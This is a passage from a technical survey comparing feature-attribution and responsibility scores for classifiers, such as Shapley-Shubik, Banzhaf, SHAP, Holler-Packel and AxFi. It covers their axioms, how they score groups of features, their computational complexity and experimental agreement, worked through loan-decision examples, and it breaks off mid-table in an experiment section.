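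### Two counterexamples to the set-based indices

A score can assign zero to every irrelevant feature and still not rank the relevant ones sensibly. Létoffé and colleagues give one example of this for the Holler-Packel index and another for the responsibility index.

In the example against Holler-Packel, the minimal sufficient sets are {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. Feature 1 guarantees the outcome by itself but belongs to only one set, so Holler-Packel ranks it below features 2 to 5, which belong to two. Shapley-Shubik gives feature 1 a score of 17/21 and features 2 to 5 only 3/70 each.

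The example against the responsibility index has the set {1,8} and ten sets of three, each containing feature 2 and a different pair from features 3 to 7. (The printed list repeats one set, evidently in place of {2,6,7}.) The index is 1/2 for features 1 and 8 and 1/3 for feature 2, but Létoffé and colleagues think feature 2 clearly matters more. The Shapley-Shubik index also ranks feature 2 above feature 1, with values of 5/14 and 4/21.

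The first example is much more convincing. A feature that guarantees an outcome alone does as much for it as any feature can, yet Holler-Packel ranks it below features that each need four others. In the second example, feature 1 does need fewer other features than feature 2, and someone looking for the smallest set of features that guarantees the outcome would want feature 1 ranked first.

### Axioms that bear on the order

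Many of the axioms concern the size of the scores, which a ranking ignores. Requiring the scores to add up to a known total gives no reason to prefer one ranking to another, since rescaling an applicant's scores changes their total but not their order. Additivity also concerns size, and it is awkward for a classifier because two yes-or-no outputs can add up to 2, which is not a label. Bienvenu and colleagues similarly conclude that, for yes-or-no database queries, only two of Shapley's four axioms are clearly desirable and one makes no sense.

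The total that scores must add up to can still affect their order indirectly. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel share all their axioms except the one that sets this total, yet only one of them ties the loan applicant's features. The total determines the scores in cases with a single set, and minimal monotonicity extends them to all other cases. Someone who wants only a ranking has no reason to accept the axiom about the total, and without it the remaining axioms allow both orders.

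Two requirements concern the order directly:

- **Sufficient sets.** If every minimal sufficient set that contains i also contains j, then j ranks at least as high as i. This is the version of minimal monotonicity that Létoffé and colleagues use.
- **Change sets.** If every minimal change set that contains i also contains j, then j ranks at least as high as i. Huang and colleagues propose this one.

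A counterfactual cause belongs to every minimal sufficient set, so it ranks first or ties for first under the sufficient-set requirement. A feature that guarantees the outcome by itself belongs to every minimal change set, so it ranks first or ties for first under the change-set requirement.

| Score | Sufficient sets | Change sets |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf score | yes | yes |
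| Responsibility index | yes | yes |
| Responsibility, from minimal change sets | yes | yes |
| Holler-Packel | yes | no |
| Deegan-Packel | yes | no |
| AxFi | no | yes |
| Responsibility, from contingency sets | no | no |
| SHAP | no | no |

Létoffé and colleagues' first example shows why Holler-Packel fails the change-set requirement. Deegan-Packel also fails it for the applicant with five conditions, where it assigns 1 to credit score and 3/2 to age, even though credit score alone is sufficient.

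AxFi fails the sufficient-set requirement. For example, a bank might require applicants to be over 20 and to have either good credit or all three of a sufficient balance, a steady job and a guarantor. For an applicant who meets all five conditions, the minimal change sets are {age}, {credit, balance}, {credit, job} and {credit, guarantor}. Age is the only counterfactual cause, but its AxFi score is 1/4, lower than credit's 3/8.

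SHAP fails both requirements even if we take signs into account. If we add an unused fifth feature to the four-feature classifier where one counterfactual cause scores −1/32, the new feature scores 0 and so ranks above the cause.

Shapley-Shubik and the Banzhaf score do best on these criteria for ranking the features behind one decision. They give irrelevant features zero, meet both requirements on the order, and agree with Létoffé and colleagues' intuitions in the example against Holler-Packel. Responsibility from minimal change sets and the responsibility index also meet both requirements. The axioms do not determine whether a tie is acceptable, however, and responsibility ties all four of the original loan applicant's features, while the other three scores put the credit score and the balance first.

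## Scores for groups of features

A ranking depends on what counts as one feature. The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores rank the loan applicant's credit score and balance above age and purpose when age and purpose count as two features. If the bank treats age and purpose as one item, "over 20 and borrowing for education", both scores rank all three items equally.

### One feature in several columns

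Many classifiers accept only numbers, so data scientists often split a feature such as the purpose of a loan into yes-or-no columns. One-hot encoding has a column for every possible purpose, and dummy encoding leaves one out. SHAP software scores each column separately, and many analysts add these scores to get one for the original feature. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) show that this sum is generally wrong, because the extra columns are extra players and change every feature's score.

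For example, suppose a bank accepts anyone who has good credit or wants the loan for education. Applicants borrow equally often for education, a car or a holiday, and half of them have good credit, whatever the purpose. One applicant has good credit and wants an education loan. Either fact alone guarantees acceptance, so purpose and credit have equal SHAP scores. With conditional expectations, which Amoukou and colleagues use, splitting the purpose into columns breaks this tie:

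| Columns for purpose | Purpose, total | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided feature | 12/72 | 12/72 |
| Education, car, holiday | 15/72 | 9/72 |
| Education, car | 13/72 | 11/72 |
| Car, holiday | 10/72 | 14/72 |

Whether purpose or credit ranks first depends on which column is left out, even though the bank's rule and the applicant are the same in every row.

The remedy is to treat all the columns as one player, so that they join a coalition together. Amoukou and colleagues prove that this gives the correct scores for both the original feature and the other features. They also tested the sum of the columns' separate scores on a model with one three-valued feature and three numerical ones. The sum's sign depended on the encoding and was often the opposite of the true score's. Over 1,000 new inputs, the errors could be huge for almost every input, and dummy encoding did much worse than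 one-hot encoding. An earlier paper on the same method, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021), varied one numerical feature and found that the errors changed too unevenly to predict in practice.

Correlated measurements are another reason to score features together. In the breast cancer experiment, for example, a single score for tumour size would probably have depended less on which of the two size measurements a model used. Naudot and colleagues also suggest grouping measurements from the same sensor, whose separate scores may be impossible to interpret.

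### Causes that work only together

Some features affect an outcome only in combination. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that rates a loan applicant as a high credit risk. SHAP ranks the purpose of the loan, the housing situation and personal status highest, but the ranking does not show which combination of features was crucial or how many features it took to produce the rating.

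Their method scores whole sets. If the outcome is y and someone fixes the features in S at their actual values, the score of S is

E(S) = 1 − log P(y | do(S)) / log P(y).

A score of 1 means that S guarantees the outcome, and a negative score means that fixing S makes the outcome less likely. In one example, a computer system fails only if two components both fail. They fail independently, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.8. When both have failed, the rarer failure scores 0.9, the more common one 0.1 and the pair 1. The algorithm tries sets from smallest to largest and stops at the first size where some set reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would return {C} and {B} for the loan applicant but omit {A, P}, which also scores 1 but is larger.

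Joint causes also arise under Halpern's modified definition. In one of his examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If 50 kg is enough, only the two companies together are a cause. If it takes 80 kg, company A is the only cause.

The loan applicant's acceptance has two joint causes, {A, B, C} and {P, B, C}. Responsibility could go to each set as a whole or to its members. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) extends the degree of responsibility to sets by counting the changes needed outside the set. The modified definition allows no such changes, so every joint cause would have degree 1 and the sets could not be ranked. Dividing that degree by the size of the set gives each member 1/3, so the four features tie again. *A Computationally Feasible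 Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* objects to equal shares, and also to scoring only the whole set, because no single feature would then be responsible.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, score the groups first and then divide the result among their members. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each believes his own choice makes almost no difference. Judged individually, each has a degree of blame close to zero, although the group is clearly to blame.

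A group's blame depends on how much its members could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and at what cost:

blame = (reduction in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N,

where N sets how much costs matter, and the group's score is the maximum over the alternatives open to it. If the fishermen share no language, coordination is very costly and the group's blame is low. The Shapley value then divides the blame among the individuals.

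The same approach works for features. If changes have zero cost, a group of features has value 1 if changing it can alter the outcome and 0 otherwise. These values define a game, and a feature's Shapley value in that game is its Shapley-Shubik score. Unlike dividing each joint cause equally among its features, this score accounts for all the groups that could have changed the outcome.

### Blocks as players

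An analyst who knows which features belong together can score each group directly. Naudot and colleagues start with a partition, which puts every feature into exactly one block. In the block game, the players are the blocks, and a coalition of blocks has the value that the original game assigns to the set of all features in those blocks.

The set-based Shapley and Banzhaf values are the ordinary values of the block game. They satisfy the same axioms as the single-feature versions and take less computation because the game has fewer players.

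The block game does not score the features inside a block. The Owen value does, by applying the Shapley method twice. The blocks arrive in random order, and the members of each block arrive one after another, also in random order, before the next block starts. A feature's Owen value is its average contribution on arrival:

ωᵢ = Σ_T Σ_K [|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m!] × [|K|! (b − |K| − 1)! / b!] × [v(T, K and i) − v(T and K)].

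Here m is the number of blocks, b is the number of features in i's block, T is a coalition of other blocks, and K is a set of other features from i's own block. If every block contains one feature, the Owen value equals the Shapley value. Otherwise, the Owen values of a block's features add up to the block's set-based Shapley value.

Naudot and colleagues illustrate the choice with a fraud classifier. A location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) all suggest a login from a suspicious place. Ordinary Shapley values measure each signal's contribution when every signal is a separate player. The set-based value measures the contribution of the login signals as a block, and the Owen value also divides that amount among them.

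### Merging age and purpose

The next table shows the scores when age and purpose form one block in the original loan example. The four conditions are still independent, and each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

| Score | A and P, each | C and B, each | Merged block {A, P} | C and B, each, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5/192 | 13/192 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
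| Banzhaf score | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| RESP | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Each of the three blocks is now sufficient alone. Under SHAP, whichever block joins first adds the full 3/16 and the others add nothing, so each scores 1/16 and the earlier ranking is replaced by a tie. Under Shapley-Shubik, the blocks also tie, at 1/3 each. The merged block's score is twice the combined score of its parts, which was 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

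RESP had a tie before age and purpose were merged, and now ranks the merged block first. Once the credit score and balance have changed to "no", three quarters of the random replacements for age and purpose lead to a refusal, compared with half of the replacements for a single condition. Only coverage still ranks credit score and balance first, because the share of inputs that match both the age and purpose conditions is the same as before.

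The Owen value for the Shapley-Shubik game gives A and P 1/6 each, and C and B 1/3 each. C and B still rank highest, but they now score twice as much as A and P instead of five times as much.

### Contribution and interaction

A block can have a high score because its features matter jointly or because several matter individually. Naudot and colleagues therefore distinguish a group's contribution as a unit from the interaction among its members. Suppose the loan applicant's features form two blocks, {A, P} and {C, B}. Either block is enough for acceptance, so each has a Shapley-Shubik score of 1/2. But A and P are useful only together, while C and B duplicate each other.

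The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens developed in 1999, measures this difference. For features i and j, it averages

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

over all sets S of other features, with the weights that the Shapley value would use if i and j were one player. In the sufficiency game, the index is 1/3 for A and P and −2/3 for C and B. A positive value means that the features reinforce each other on average, and a negative value means that they overlap.

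The change in score from merging features is not a reliable measure of how they interact. If a bank requires three conditions and an applicant meets them all, each condition has a Shapley-Shubik score of 1/3. Any two of them reinforce each other, with an interaction index of 1/2, yet merging them reduces their combined score from 2/3 to 1/2. With the Banzhaf value, the score of two merged features always equals the sum of their separate scores, whether they reinforce each other or overlap, but this rule does not extend to larger groups.

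### The contraction axiom

Under the contraction axiom of Biradar and colleagues, if a group contains no irrelevant features, its score after merging must not exceed the sum of its members' scores. The score must equal that sum if the group is the smallest minimal sufficient set for each of its members.

Age and purpose meet the condition for equality, so their merged block's score of 1 equals 1/2 + 1/2. Merging age with the credit score also gives a block with a score of 1, but this is less than the sum of their separate scores, 1/2 + 1, because the credit score is sufficient without the age.

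The case of equality also explains the formula for the responsibility index. Suppose k features form the only minimal sufficient set. Merging them produces a feature that is sufficient alone, and another axiom requires such a feature to score 1. By contraction, the k original scores must sum to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/k. The monotonicity axiom then extends this value to every feature whose smallest minimal sufficient set has k members.

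SHAP and Shapley-Shubik both violate contraction in the loan example, since merging age and purpose into one block gives a score higher than the sum of their separate scores. Contraction is useful because it prevents merging from inflating a group's score, but merging can still change the ranking. Under the responsibility index, age and purpose rank below the credit score when separate and tie with it when merged.

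### Choosing the division

Four ways of dividing the loan applicant's features give these Shapley-Shubik totals:

| Players | A and P, total | C and B, total |
|---|---|---|
| A, P, C, B | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| {A, P}, C, B | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A, P, {C, B} | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {A, P}, {C, B} | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The share for age and purpose triples from the first row to the last, although the rule and the applicant do not change. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different partitions, because each partition defines a different game. For example, comparing the score of 1/3 for the merged block {A, P} with the original 5/12 for the credit score would have no clear meaning.

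Responsibility also depends on how the features are grouped. In the 11–0 election, each voter had degree 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* considers the same 11 votes divided into two indivisible blocks, one of eight and one of three. The holder of the eight votes has degree 1, and the holder of the three has degree 0. If holders may split their votes, the degree of the holder of three rises to 1/2, because an even split of the eight votes would make the other three decisive. The holder of a single vote against a block of 1,000 would also have degree 1/2.

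Naudot and colleagues recommend treating features as a block only if they form a real unit, such as features that people would naturally interpret or remove together. For a loan applicant, a sensible default is to treat each item on the application form as one unit. The purpose of the loan is then one feature, even if the classifier uses several columns for it, and it remains separate from age. A bank that prefers broader categories, such as "finances", should choose them before calculating any scores and list the features in each category beside the ranking.

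## The cost of computing the scores

Each feature or group scored separately doubles the number of coalitions. The loan example has 16 coalitions and 16 possible inputs, few enough to check by hand. A classifier with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion of each. Whether a score can be computed without going through them all depends on the score and the kind of classifier.

### What "hard" means

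An algorithm takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. Such values are quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds them. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

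The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as finding how many choices of values make a formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make every problem in #P solvable in polynomial time. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard or #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Hardness describes the worst case, so the scores may be much easier to compute for a particular classifier.

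The table compares six scores for classifiers with yes-or-no features. A Boolean circuit computes its output with AND, OR and NOT gates. It is decomposable if the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature, and deterministic if no two inputs to an OR gate can be true at the same time. Responsibility here is based on minimal change sets, and SHAP assumes independent features.

| Classifier | SHAP | Responsibility | AxFi | Responsibility index | Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores |
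|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | polynomial | polynomial for the highest score | can need an exponentially long list | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| General formula | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural network | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |

Computing any of these scores is at least NP-hard when the classifier is a general Boolean formula. At least one feature has a score above zero exactly when the classifier gives some input a different outcome from the one being explained, and deciding whether such an input exists is the satisfiability problem. The same hardness applies to neural networks, because a few neurons can reproduce each gate in a formula.

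### SHAP and the expected output

Bertossi and colleagues proved that SHAP is #P-hard with a short argument based on efficiency. It uses monotone 2CNF formulas such as (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), which join pairs of features without negation. Making every feature true satisfies such a formula, but counting all the assignments that satisfy it is #P-hard.

The formula can be treated as a classifier whose features are each independently true half the time. Its expected output is then the number of satisfying choices divided by 2ⁿ. For the entity whose features are all true, the SHAP scores sum to 1 minus this expected output. In the example, the scores are 2/24, 5/24 and 2/24, so they sum to 3/8 and the number of satisfying choices is 8 × (1 − 3/8) = 5. A fast algorithm for SHAP would therefore also give a fast way to count satisfying choices.

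SHAP scores can also be computed from expected outputs if the features are independent. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that the two problems are then exactly as hard as each other. Suppose we flip a biased coin for each feature to decide whether to fix it at the entity's value or draw it from the population. The features remain independent, so a method for computing expected outputs still applies. The expected output is now a weighted average of the worths of all coalitions, where each weight depends on the coalition's size and the coin's bias. Repeating the calculation with n different biases gives enough linear equations to find the total worth of the coalitions of each size. The SHAP formula needs only these totals, calculated once with the feature in question set to "yes" and once with it set to "no".

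Computing SHAP scores therefore takes polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, and forests that add up the outputs of their trees. It is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, which apply an S-shaped function to a weighted sum, and even for logistic regression, which is a single such unit.

### A polynomial algorithm for circuits

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct algorithm for deterministic and decomposable circuits. Decision trees are a special case, because each path is an AND of tests on different features and no input follows two paths. These two properties simplify the arithmetic because they allow probabilities to be added at an OR gate and multiplied at an AND gate.

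The loan rule, (A and P) or C or B, is not deterministic as written, since an applicant can meet several grounds at once. But the bank refuses exactly when "not (A and P)", "not C" and "not B" all hold, and these three parts share no features. To score C, the algorithm first sets C to "no". It then works upwards from the features. For each part of the rule and each number k, it adds up the probabilities that the part is true over all ways to fix k of its features at the applicant's values:

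| Part of the rule | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, P or B alone | 1/2 | 1 | | |
| A and P | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | |
| not (A and P) | 3/4 | 1 | 0 | |
| not B | 1/2 | 0 | | |
| Refusal: not (A and P), and not B | 3/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

At an AND gate, the algorithm multiplies the inputs' totals for each way to split the k fixed features between them, then adds the products. For "A and P" with one feature fixed, this gives 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1. At a NOT gate, the algorithm subtracts the input's total for each set size from the number of sets of that size.

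With C at "yes" the bank never refuses, so the last row shows the full difference C makes. The Shapley weights are 1/4 for k = 0 and 1/12 for k = 1, and a random applicant has good credit half the time. The SHAP score is therefore 1/2 × (3/8 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/12) = 13/192, which matches the earlier hand calculation.

Ignoring the time spent handling large fractions, the running time is proportional to the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features. Arenas and colleagues extend the method to features with more than two values. They also show that computing SHAP scores becomes #P-hard again if either property is dropped.

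### SHAP on raw data

These fast methods assume independent features. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP scores with conditional expectations is #P-hard when the population is a dataset, even for classifiers that depend on a single feature. With marginal expectations, that case is trivial because the one feature receives the entire attribution.

The hardness result also affects TreeSHAP, an algorithm for decision trees that takes its population from the tree. Its developers described it as exact and polynomial, but Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example where it produces wrong scores. They also show that the problem it is meant to solve is #P-hard, so a version that is both exact and fast is unlikely to exist.

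Bertossi and colleagues nevertheless computed exact scores on raw data with up to 30 features. Their algorithm adds features to a coalition one at a time and stops when all the rows that still match the entity have the same outcome, because fixing more features then makes no difference. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it can often stop early on real datasets.

### Responsibility as a series of yes-or-no questions

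Responsibility can be computed by binary search, without counting. Each step tests whether a variable's degree of responsibility is at least 1/k, with k in the middle of the remaining range, and the answer halves that range. For 1,000 variables, about ten tests are enough. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman (2008) proved that for Boolean circuits under the original definition, each test is a problem in NP. They also proved that computing the degree of responsibility is complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of NP questions.

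Chockler and Halpern showed that the questions are harder in general causal models, whose variables can take more than two values. In these models, the questions belong to the next level of complexity above NP, where a typical problem is to decide whether some choice works against every possible response. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* places the problem at this level even for yes-or-no variables under the updated definition. That definition is more demanding because every subset of the contingency changes has to pass the test.

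Responsibility can be hard to compute even for classifiers, which are simpler than most causal models. If every condition can only help the applicant, one can easily check a proposed minimal change set by setting its members to "no", seeing whether the bank refuses, and then restoring them one at a time to see whether each was needed. Finding a small set is hard, however. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) proves that deciding whether a degree of responsibility is at least 1/k is NP-complete even in very simple monotone models.

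The search is easy in a decision tree. Each leaf with a different outcome gives a list of the features whose tests the entity fails on the path to that leaf. Changing those features can alter the outcome, and every minimal change set appears among these lists. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore has at most 999 minimal change sets. For a deterministic and decomposable circuit, an upward pass like the one for SHAP can count the inputs with a different outcome at each distance from the entity. This identifies the features with the highest responsibility but does not give the scores of the rest.

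In 2025, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues presented a linear-time algorithm for read-once formulas, where each feature appears only once. The loan rule is read-once, and the algorithm takes two passes:

1. **Upwards:** find how many features must change to reverse each part of the rule. "A and P" takes one change, "(A and P) or C" takes two, and the whole rule takes three.
2. **Downwards:** for each feature, add up the changes needed elsewhere before that feature matters. For the credit score, the balance costs one change and "A and P" costs another, so its responsibility is 1/(1+2) = 1/3.

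### Searching with growing contingency sets

Someone with black-box access cannot use any of this structure and has to search. For n features with d values each, testing one feature under every contingency set of size c takes at most

C(n − 1, c) × (d − 1)ᶜ × d

calls to the classifier, where C(n − 1, c) is the number of possible contingency sets. Each contingency feature has d − 1 new values, and for each combination the search tries all d values of the feature being scored. With 30 features of 10 values each, the maximum grows quickly:

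| Size of contingency set | Classifier calls for one feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2,610 |
| 2 | 328,860 |
| 3 | 26,637,660 |

Bertossi and colleagues report that the RESP search usually ends without any contingency changes, because most features have a positive COUNTER score. They timed the search on 846 card transactions that a classifier had labelled as fraud, with 30 numerical features and at most one contingency change. It took less than 4 minutes in total when each feature was divided into 10 ranges, and about 11 hours with 500 ranges.

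By contrast, exact SHAP on the raw data ran faster with more ranges. It took 17 minutes with 8,000 ranges and more than 16 hours with 500, and it had not finished after 24 hours with 100. Narrow ranges leave few matching rows, so the algorithm can stop early, but they make the scores less informative.

Limiting the search to small contingency sets provably helps with database queries. Bertossi explains that testing whether a row's responsibility exceeds a threshold is NP-complete for a common class of queries, but that the difficulty depends mainly on how low the threshold is. Finding only the highly responsible rows is therefore feasible even in a large database.

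### Leaving the search to a solver

In answer-set programming, a user writes rules that describe a solution, and a general-purpose solver finds everything that fits them. Bertossi uses this method for responsibility from minimal change sets. In plain words, the rules are:

- Start with the entity.
- While the outcome stays the same, choose a feature and give it a different value.
- Stop when the outcome changes.
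- Never return to the original entity.
- Record which features differ from the original.

In one example, the entity is (0, 1, 1), and changing the second feature alone alters the outcome. One solution makes only this change, while another first changes the first feature, which has no effect. To exclude longer solutions, the program adds weak constraints, whose violations the solver minimizes. Each changed feature violates one constraint, so only the solutions with the fewest changes remain. The second feature therefore has responsibility 1.

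With these constraints, the program finds only the features with the highest responsibility. Its main advantage is that an analyst can exclude impossible applicants by adding a rule, without rewriting the search. The solver can also call a black-box classifier as an external program.

### Listing the minimal sufficient sets

A set is sufficient for a decision tree if the fixed values block every path to a leaf with a different outcome, which is easy to check. For a general formula, an automated reasoner has to find a proof of sufficiency.

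The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices are usually calculated from a full list of minimal sufficient sets. MARCO, a standard algorithm for analysing contradictory formulas, can produce this list. It keeps track of which sets of features it has ruled out and repeats these steps:

1. Pick any set that remains.
2. If the set is sufficient, remove features one at a time for as long as it stays sufficient. The result is a minimal sufficient set. Rule out every set that contains it.
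3. If the set is not sufficient, add features one at a time for as long as it stays insufficient. The features still outside form a minimal change set. Rule out every set that contains none of them.

For the loan applicant, MARCO might start with all four features and reduce them to {B}. It could then reduce {A, P, C} to {C}, and find that {A, P} is already minimal. The next set, {A}, is insufficient and cannot be enlarged without becoming sufficient, so {P, C, B} is a minimal change set. {P} likewise leads to {A, C, B}, and no sets remain to check.

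Each round finds one new minimal set, so the loan example takes five rounds. The applicant who meets all 20 conditions when 10 are enough has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets and 167,960 minimal change sets, so that case takes 352,716 rounds.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

The responsibility index depends only on the smallest sets, but computing it is NP-hard even for decision trees. The highest index among the features gives the size of the smallest sufficient set, which is a smallest hitting set of the minimal change sets. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, and small decision trees can represent every instance of that problem.

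The construction starts with any collection of sets that together contain n features, and adds n + 1 extra features, called switches, for each set. The tree tests the switches in turn. At the first switch that has changed, it refuses if every feature in the corresponding set has changed too. Otherwise, including when no switch has changed, it accepts. Turning an acceptance into a refusal therefore requires changing a switch and every feature in its set. Fixing all n original features guarantees acceptance, whereas blocking even one set through its switches requires fixing all n + 1 of them. A smallest sufficient set therefore contains no switches and is a smallest hitting set of the original collection.

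Computing the Banzhaf score is #P-hard for decision trees because the score can be used to count sufficient sets. Suppose a new feature at the top of the tree guarantees acceptance when it keeps its original value and otherwise leads to the old tree. The new feature is critical for exactly those sets that are insufficient in the old tree, so the number of sufficient sets in the old tree can be computed from its Banzhaf score. If the original sets are pairs, that number can be used to compute how many assignments satisfy a monotone 2CNF formula. A similar argument with several new features and a system of linear equations shows that the Shapley-Shubik score is also #P-hard to compute. Replacing the expected output with sufficiency corrects SHAP's treatment of irrelevant features but loses SHAP's speed on decision trees.

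### The polynomial case of AxFi

AxFi avoids this problem on decision trees because it needs only the minimal change sets. Suppose a bank checks 20 documents in turn. At the first missing document, it asks for a substitute and accepts or refuses the applicant based only on whether they provide it. If no document is missing, it accepts. The decision tree for these checks has only 41 leaves.

For an applicant who has all 20 documents and all 20 substitutes, the minimal change sets are the 20 pairs of a document and its substitute. Each minimal sufficient set contains one member of each pair, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such sets. AxFi can read the 20 pairs from the tree and give each of the 40 features a score of 1/20 × 1/2 = 1/40.

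This advantage disappears for classifiers with few minimal sufficient sets and many minimal change sets. If an applicant qualifies on 20 separate grounds with two conditions each, there are 20 minimal sufficient sets and 2²⁰ minimal change sets.

Huang and colleagues found the same contrast in their experiments. On three classification trees, AxFi ran about three to four times as fast as the Deegan-Packel index. On boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many trees, both could be very slow. On a vehicle dataset, each took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP, although the researchers estimated AxFi's weights by sampling.

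Some scores are easier to compute for database queries than for classifiers. A query that combines three conditions has minimal supports of at most three rows, so a computer can check every set of up to three rows. Bienvenu and colleagues proved in 2025 that their weighted sums, including Deegan-Packel, take polynomial time in the size of the database for all unions of such queries. The Shapley value based on assigning 1 to a set that supports the answer and 0 to any other is #P-hard to compute even for some very simple queries. A classifier's minimal sufficient sets have no such size limit, and Bienvenu and colleagues accept that adapting their scores to classifiers would make them harder to compute than SHAP.

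### Sampling

Sampling can estimate SHAP scores with marginal expectations to within a small error, even for a black-box classifier. Each trial draws a random order of the features and a random member of the population, and records how the outcome changes when the feature being scored is added to those before it in the order. This takes two classifier calls and gives −1, 0 or 1. By a standard statistical bound, about 74,000 trials are enough to bring the average within 0.01 of the true score with 95% probability, however many features there are. Probabilistic causal impact also relies on sampling.

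An absolute error of 0.01 can still be large compared with a small score. Arenas and colleagues proved that, under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the error small relative to the score, even for formulas as simple as (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3). For the same type of formula, a fast algorithm can estimate the number of satisfying assignments with a small relative error. SHAP is harder to estimate because it depends on differences, and subtracting one accurate estimate from another that is nearly equal can leave mostly error.

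A ranking requires only comparisons between scores, but Arenas and colleagues also proved, under similar assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always determine which of two features has the higher SHAP score, even for formulas without negation. Since sampling can separate features whose scores differ clearly, the hard cases must involve very small differences, and a loan applicant loses little if two features with almost equal scores swap places.

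Sampling is much less useful for proving sufficiency. In the earlier example of a classifier with 20 features, fixing the first feature leaves 524,288 possible inputs, and only one of them has a different label. Random trials would almost certainly miss it, and someone with black-box access might have to test every input to be sure.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the SHAP scores together. It runs the classifier on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear equation to the results. Each feature's coefficient in the equation is its estimated score. Bertossi and colleagues compared KernelSHAP with their exact algorithm on credit data with 23 features. KernelSHAP took 0.78 seconds per applicant on average, and the exact algorithm took 19.8 seconds. However, for 58% of the applicants, the two methods' top four features had at most two in common.

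Bertossi and colleagues attribute the difference to the approximation. The choice of expectations may also have contributed, because their exact algorithm uses conditional expectations while KernelSHAP usually uses marginal ones. Sampling more coalitions would not remove any difference caused by this.

### Splitting the input into parts

ReX estimates responsibility for image classifiers, whose inputs can have many thousands of pixels. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues adapted it to tables of yes-or-no features as B-ReX, which came closer to exact responsibility in their tests than the other black-box methods did. The algorithm works from large parts of the input to small ones:

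1. Divide the features into a few parts.
2. Hide different combinations of parts from the classifier. For each part, find the smallest number k of other parts to hide before that part decides the outcome.
3. Give every feature in the part a provisional responsibility of 1/(1+k), or 0 if no combination makes the part decisive.
4. Divide each part with a positive score into smaller parts and repeat.

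If the algorithm splits 16 features into four parts at each step, it tests at most 16 combinations at the first level and 16 within each part, or 80 in total. Testing every combination of single features would take 65,536 tests. Testing fewer combinations makes the scores less accurate, because features that matter only in combination may end up in different parts. B-ReX uses earlier estimates to choose the divisions, grouping features with low responsibility together and examining the others more closely.

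## How far the rankings agree in experiments

The axioms imply that two scores can rank the same features differently, but not how often this happens for real decisions. Researchers have tested this on credit applications, card payments, artificial formulas and film recommendations. The results depend heavily on how each study measures agreement and on the population each score uses.

### Credit risk in 2020

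Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP and SHAP on public data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The data describe 10,459 people by 23 features, and the classifier predicts whether someone will make a payment more than 90 days late. It predicted late payment for 1,020 of the 1,975 people in the test set, and the team explained those predictions.

The classifier also provides its own ranking. It sorts the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and recent credit inquiries, calculates a risk for each group and combines the ten risks. Its explanation consists of the two groups that add most to the final risk and, within each, the one or two features that add most to the group's risk. Calculating this explanation requires more than black-box access.

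The study compared each person's top four features under the different methods, ignoring order. It measured overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of four have a coefficient of 1/7 if they share one feature, 1/3 if they share two, and 1 if they share all four.

| Lists compared | Mean Jaccard coefficient |
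|---|---|
| RESP and the model's own explanation | 0.276 |
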